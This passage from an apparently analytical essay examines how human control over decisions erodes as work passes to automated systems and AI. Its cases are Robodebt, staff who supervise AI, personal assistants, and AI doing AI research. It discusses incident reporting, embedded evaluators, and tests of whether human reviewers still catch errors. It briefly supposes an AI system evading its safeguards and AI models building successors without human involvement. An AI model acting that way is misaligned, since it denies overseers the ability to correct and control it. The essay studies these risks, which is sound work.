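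The abstract gives a standardised effect of 0.40 across 799 people. This means someone who saw the either-or chart would rate the impact higher than someone who saw the continuous one about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the chart had no effect. That is a useful gain from changing a chart, but it doesn't show that anybody would do more about the problem. An either-or chart can also make a gradual change look more sudden than it was.

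### Reporting incidents

California and New York have passed laws requiring large AI developers to report serious safety incidents. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), California's law has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives them 72 hours. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million.

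These laws deal with missing information. If a developer discovers that one of its systems has evaded its safeguards, the state should hear about it within days, when it might otherwise never have heard. But a 72-hour deadline has to start from a specific event, and a slow loss of control may not include one. When the last of a hundred government offices automates its approvals, nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has been hurt. The offices are also customers, not developers, so they would have nothing to report.

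A register of incidents could be falsely reassuring. If AI systems become more reliable, incidents may become less frequent while people trust the systems with more decisions. Someone who judged human control by the register would conclude that control was improving.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some AI companies now let outsiders work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced its own programme, with four organisations including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

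People in this position can find out things that no customer or regulator would think to ask about. They are probably the best available answer to the problem that Chiopris and her co-authors describe, because someone who reads internal messages and attends meetings is more likely to learn what a company's leaders want. They might also notice a dangerous system before it causes an incident.

METR's staff would learn much less about what happens once a system is in use outside the company. A hospital could stop employing anyone able to overrule its scheduling software, for example, and they wouldn't be there to see it. They may also get used to what they do see. An evaluator who has spent five years inside a company could come to judge it by the standards of two years ago, as people judge the weather by recent years, so there is a case for replacing evaluators regularly or having newcomers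 review their work.

### Measuring who decides

Neither incident reports nor evaluators would show how many decisions people still make. Somebody would have to measure that directly in the organisations that use AI.

Counting human approvals, the obvious method, is a poor way to detect a loss of control. Two benefits offices might each handle 10,000 applications a month, with reviewers who sign off on every decision by hand and overrule the software 10 times. Their figures would be identical even if one office had excellent software and careful reviewers while reviewers in the other clicked without reading. An inspector could tell the offices apart by slipping in 50 applications on which the software has made an obvious mistake. If reviewers in one office catch 45 of the mistakes and reviewers in the other catch 2, only the first group is exercising any control.

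A second test would be to switch the AI off. The Polish colonoscopy figures exist because doctors still did some examinations without AI. An office could work without it for one week a year and publish whether it finished that week's work. The public would then have a yes-or-no result, like the record of whether the lake froze, and repeated failures would be harder to overlook than a slow decline in staff numbers.

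The research on weather and coloured dots suggests two precautions. Whoever publishes the figures should compare them with a fixed year, such as the last one before the office automated, rather than the recent past. They should also write down at the start what counts as a human decision and keep to that definition, because people's sense of what counts may drift without their noticing.

Even careful measurement would miss some losses of control. An office could catch every planted mistake and pass its yearly test yet have no say in which applicants the software favours, because the supplier decides that. Control over AI includes deciding what the systems are for, which is harder to measure than approvals. The figures would also do little for people like the warehouse workers, who already know that software sets their shifts and need someone with the power to change that.

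## Four cases in which people hand decisions to machines

Voters and AI users can differ in whom they fear, who drives the change, what the person deciding gains, and who can see the loss. These four differences need not go together. A company racing a competitor has a rival to fear, as a partisan voter does, but may not notice what it is losing. A clerk may fear nobody and still know exactly which manager automated her job. The comparison with partisan voting can therefore fit one use of automation fairly well and another hardly at all, so we can check each use on all four points.

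### Welfare debts in Australia

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process, later known as Robodebt, to find welfare recipients it had supposedly overpaid. It was a simple system, not modern AI, and its central calculation was a division by 26.

The benefit a person could receive depended on what she earned each fortnight. The software took her income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period, and compared the result with what she had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the government asked her to explain the difference. If she couldn't, it demanded money back.

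A student might earn $1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then study for the other 16 and truthfully report no earnings while she receives benefits. Her yearly income of $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $500 in each of those 16 fortnights, or $8,000 in all. An expert who wrote a report on the scheme explained in The Conversation that averaging was particularly unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

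In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the judge who approved the final settlement, called the Robodebt scheme a fiasco in public administration. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,100 each, and collected about A$751 million. Beach also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

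In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the law would need changing. But the proposal that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging and said no new law was necessary. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the scheme.

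The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) recounts what followed. By the end of 2016 the public was complaining about inaccurate debts, and some critics suggested that averaging was unlawful. The government paused the scheme in January 2017. It resumed after the Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, concluded in April that it was lawful. A senior official had misled the Ombudsman's investigation. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019, nearly three years after the public criticism, that aspects of the method broke the law.

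Settling who was to blame took much longer. A new government set up a Royal Commission in 2022, and the following year the Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption body. In March 2026 that body found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled officers of another department who were helping to prepare the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made could not be used in a criminal trial.

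Compensation has also been slow. Victims received about A$112 million under a 2021 settlement. Documents that the Royal Commission made public then led to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, which Beach approved in June 2026. On current projections, the last individually assessed claims will be paid in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

People could support Robodebt without fearing a rival party, but the government did give them welfare cheats to resent. Morrison had said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Voters angry about cheats may have been less inclined to ask how the government identified them. But ending the scheme would not have put cheats in office, so a voter who objected to it risked much less than a partisan who helps the other side win.

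The officials behaved more like an incumbent than like the directors of the hundred offices, who would have accepted a regulator's refusal. When lawyers objected, the proposal went forward without the part that worried them, and when the Ombudsman investigated, an official misled the investigation. But the promised savings are enough to explain this, even if nobody wanted to take power away from citizens.

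Each recipient could see her own debt but not the legal advice or the other 433,000 cases. Some people appealed to a tribunal, which repeatedly rejected averaging, but the scheme continued. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-instance decisions where people could easily find them.

Robodebt came to light because it issued wrong debts, and the people harmed appealed and eventually brought a class action. Accurate software could have taken the same decisions away from officials without giving anyone a reason to sue, so anyone generalizing from Robodebt would probably overestimate how likely people are to discover a loss of control.

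### Staff who supervise AI

Private companies are making a less dramatic change. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports the findings of a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that studied how firms used generative AI. Between 2023 and 2025, the group held dozens of interviews with people leading AI projects at more than 20 companies, and ran more than six events with representatives of over 50 companies. Most of the companies were large and well established, and they were mainly in health care, retail, manufacturing and finance. The group also used a large late-2023 survey of workers.

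Across these companies, people were moving from doing tasks to supervising them. Some customer service workers, for instance, had begun to oversee a bot's conversations with customers instead of talking to customers themselves. Armstrong and Shah compare these workers to machinists, who once operated mills by hand and now watch a mill carry out a computer program.

They found no consistent effect on the skills that jobs required. Some tools were meant to let less skilled people do a task, while others required at least as much expertise as before. Supervisory jobs also vary widely in quality. Operating a nuclear plant is usually interesting and well paid, but people who oversee automated machines in factories often earn less, and employers find those jobs harder to fill.

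The researchers often interviewed managers rather than the staff whose jobs had changed, so the study is better evidence of what companies intended than of what workers lost. Supervising software is also not a loss of control if the supervisor understands the work and can overrule the software.

Whether supervisors will stay that capable is less certain. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in an August 2026 position paper that people who must keep approving an AI agent's actions may start to pay less attention, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills supervisors need. The MIT group, whose study the article connects with gradual disempowerment, did not measure either effect.

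Fear plays some part in these companies' decisions. Business leaders like to paraphrase a prediction by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI won't take your job but someone who knows AI will. But fear of rivals also slowed adoption. After ChatGPT appeared, many companies blocked it for a while, partly because they worried that their confidential data might appear in its answers to competitors.

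No single person drives the change across the economy, but within a company people can often identify who made a decision. Armstrong and Shah found that companies had deployed AI in very different ways and that employees had considerable discretion over how they used it. Competition had not yet forced everyone to make the same choice, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a firm to keep more human control.

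AI relieves workers of tedious tasks. It may also make them look good, because it can help them produce impressive work that contains errors or that they don't understand. These workers are best placed to see the problem, but they have a reason to keep quiet about it. Murray writes in *10 levers for shaping generative AI that truly improves worker performance* that many organisations depend on trust between the people who analyse information and those who act on it, so nobody may notice a mistake or trace it to its source.

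Armstrong and Shah suggest that employers introduce random errors and reward staff who catch them. This would let managers check their workers, but it wouldn't help workers who thought their managers had automated too much.

### An assistant for personal decisions

A newly retired man asks an AI assistant to plan his meals. He finds it useful, so he has it compare health insurance policies, and eventually he asks it whether he should move to his daughter's town.

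In Chin and colleagues' terms, the man gives up only minor control when he lets the assistant choose his dinner, because he can still change the larger goal that dinner serves, such as staying healthy. If he asks the assistant what he ought to want from retirement, he begins to delegate the larger goals too. They list replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as one way of losing control. If the man no longer decided for himself what to ask for, he could lose control even while getting everything he asked for.

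The man who takes advice from an assistant doesn't fear anybody, and he chooses to hand over his decisions, although the company that makes the assistant gains if he keeps returning. He saves time and probably feels surer of his decisions. He can read every answer, but he can't compare his life with the one he would have chosen without advice, and his daughter might notice a difference before he does.

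Of the four cases, this is the least like partisan voting. The man can stop tomorrow without helping anyone he dislikes. He would have more reason to defend his use of the assistant if he became attached to it, like the few Claude users who treated Claude as a romantic partner. And if millions of people asked the same assistant what to want, this would no longer be a private matter, because the company behind it could influence them all at once.

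### AI research done by AI

AI companies are handing over their own work too. In June 2026 Anthropic published a post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about how much of its work Claude now does. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged, and that each engineer was shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. One employee quoted by The Decoder had not personally written any code for about five months.

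If both figures describe the same code, an engineer who used to be responsible for 1,000 new lines a quarter is now responsible for 8,000, and Claude wrote at least 6,400 of them. She has no more time to read them than before, so she must either check each line less carefully or rely on software to check it.

Productivity hasn't risen as much as the volume of code. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. When the company surveyed 130 employees in March 2026, the median estimate was that its Mythos Preview model had increased output fourfold, and Anthropic thought the true number was a bit lower.

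Claude can also do research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing results. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap they set out to close, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. At that price, a company that used only human researchers would struggle to keep up with a competitor that used agents.

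The next step would be for AI to build its own successors. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published in May, Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. Anthropic warned in its June post that each version of Claude could then build the next without human involvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Axios adds that in December 2025 OpenAI described this process as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it.

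Of the people in the four cases, those who run these companies reason most like partisans. An executive who believes her company is more careful than its competitors can tell herself that slowing down would only put a less careful company in the lead. It is also easy to identify who is driving the handover, since a few companies make these decisions deliberately, although each can point to pressure from the others. The companies gain speed and a better chance of staying ahead.

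People inside the companies can see far more of the change than anyone else. The public has to rely mostly on what the companies publish, and to a lesser extent on the evaluators who now work inside those companies.

Anthropic did, however, ask for limits that would apply to itself, whereas partisans seldom ask for rules that would restrain their own side. Fortune describes the post as urging an industrywide pause, while The Decoder's headline refers to an AI "pause button", which would let people stop AI development later even if nobody wanted to stop it now. Either request suggests that Anthropic might slow down if its competitors did too. But a company risks little by proposing a pause that it expects others to reject, so the request is weaker evidence of restraint than slowing down alone would be.

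### How the cases compare

| Case | Whom people fear | Who drives the change | What the person deciding gains | Who can see the loss | How close to partisan voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Welfare cheats, who could not take office | Ministers and officials | Expected budget savings | Recipients saw their own debts, and some officials knew the legal problem | Partly similar, and more so once politicians disputed the blame |
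| Staff supervising AI | Competing firms and colleagues | Many managers and employees | Less tedious work and faster results | Often only the person who used the AI | Not very close |
| Personal assistant | Usually nobody | The user, encouraged by the developer | Time and reassurance | The user in part, and perhaps family or friends | Furthest away |
| AI research done by AI | Rival companies | A few companies, each under pressure from the others | Speed and a leading position | Mainly people inside the companies | Close for executives, much less so for the public |

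The person who decides doesn't always bear the loss. A partisan voter lives under the government he helps to elect, but Robodebt's victims didn't choose the software, and most people have no say in how AI companies do research. AI executives may reason like partisans even if the public hasn't excused anything. In that case, findings about voters would apply more to the executives than to everyone else.

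### How a failure can create sides

The answers in the table can change after a visible failure. People then look for someone to blame, and if the culprit belongs to a party, condemning him helps the other party.

This happened with Robodebt, at least among politicians. In May 2022 a Senate committee called for a Royal Commission, but government senators dissented from its report (Parliament of Australia, *Accountability and justice*, 2022). After a change of government, Rowland, the Labor minister who announced the second settlement, blamed the "heartless and disastrous policies of the former Liberal government" (*Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*). Morrison welcomed the anti-corruption findings, which he says cleared him of the allegation that he had misled Cabinet (*Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, 2026).

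Supporters of each party can therefore cite an official inquiry in their favour, but that doesn't show that ordinary Australians divided along party lines. Robodebt was a government programme from the start, so party loyalty could have affected how people judged it even before anyone knew who was responsible.

Still, the sequence shows how, once one difference from partisan norm-breaking disappears, the others can too. When a hidden loss becomes visible, people can look for someone to blame. That person's allies and enemies may then form opposing sides, and someone who only wanted a cheaper or quicker service may find her own side defending it. She then has a new reason to excuse the failure.

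Party rivalry can also help. The change of government in 2022 led to the Royal Commission, which helped establish who was responsible, and the documents it released led to a settlement several times larger than the first. But the scheme had already ended in 2019 under the government that introduced it, after the Solicitor-General's advice and in the same month that victims filed their class action.

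Blaming individuals can also distract people from problems that would remain even if everyone involved were honest. The Royal Commission's recommendations on automated decisions address some of these problems, and they don't depend on finding someone to blame. The Commission wanted people to have a clear way to seek a review, and departments to explain in plain language how their systems work and publish the algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions.

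If an AI company's system caused a disaster, its competitors and critics would have reason to publicise the company's role, and politicians who had promoted the company would have reason to play it down. Voters might then follow their own party. They would be less likely to divide along party lines if both parties had supported the company, or if they could vote on a rule separately from the politicians who proposed it, as they did with data centres. Supporters of new limits on AI therefore have a better chance of winning over both sides if they act before either party is blamed.

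Many losses of control may cause no scandal and leave nobody to blame, for example when supervisors gradually stop reading what they approve but the software rarely makes a mistake. People would then have no partisan reason to excuse the loss, but nothing would prompt them to correct it either.
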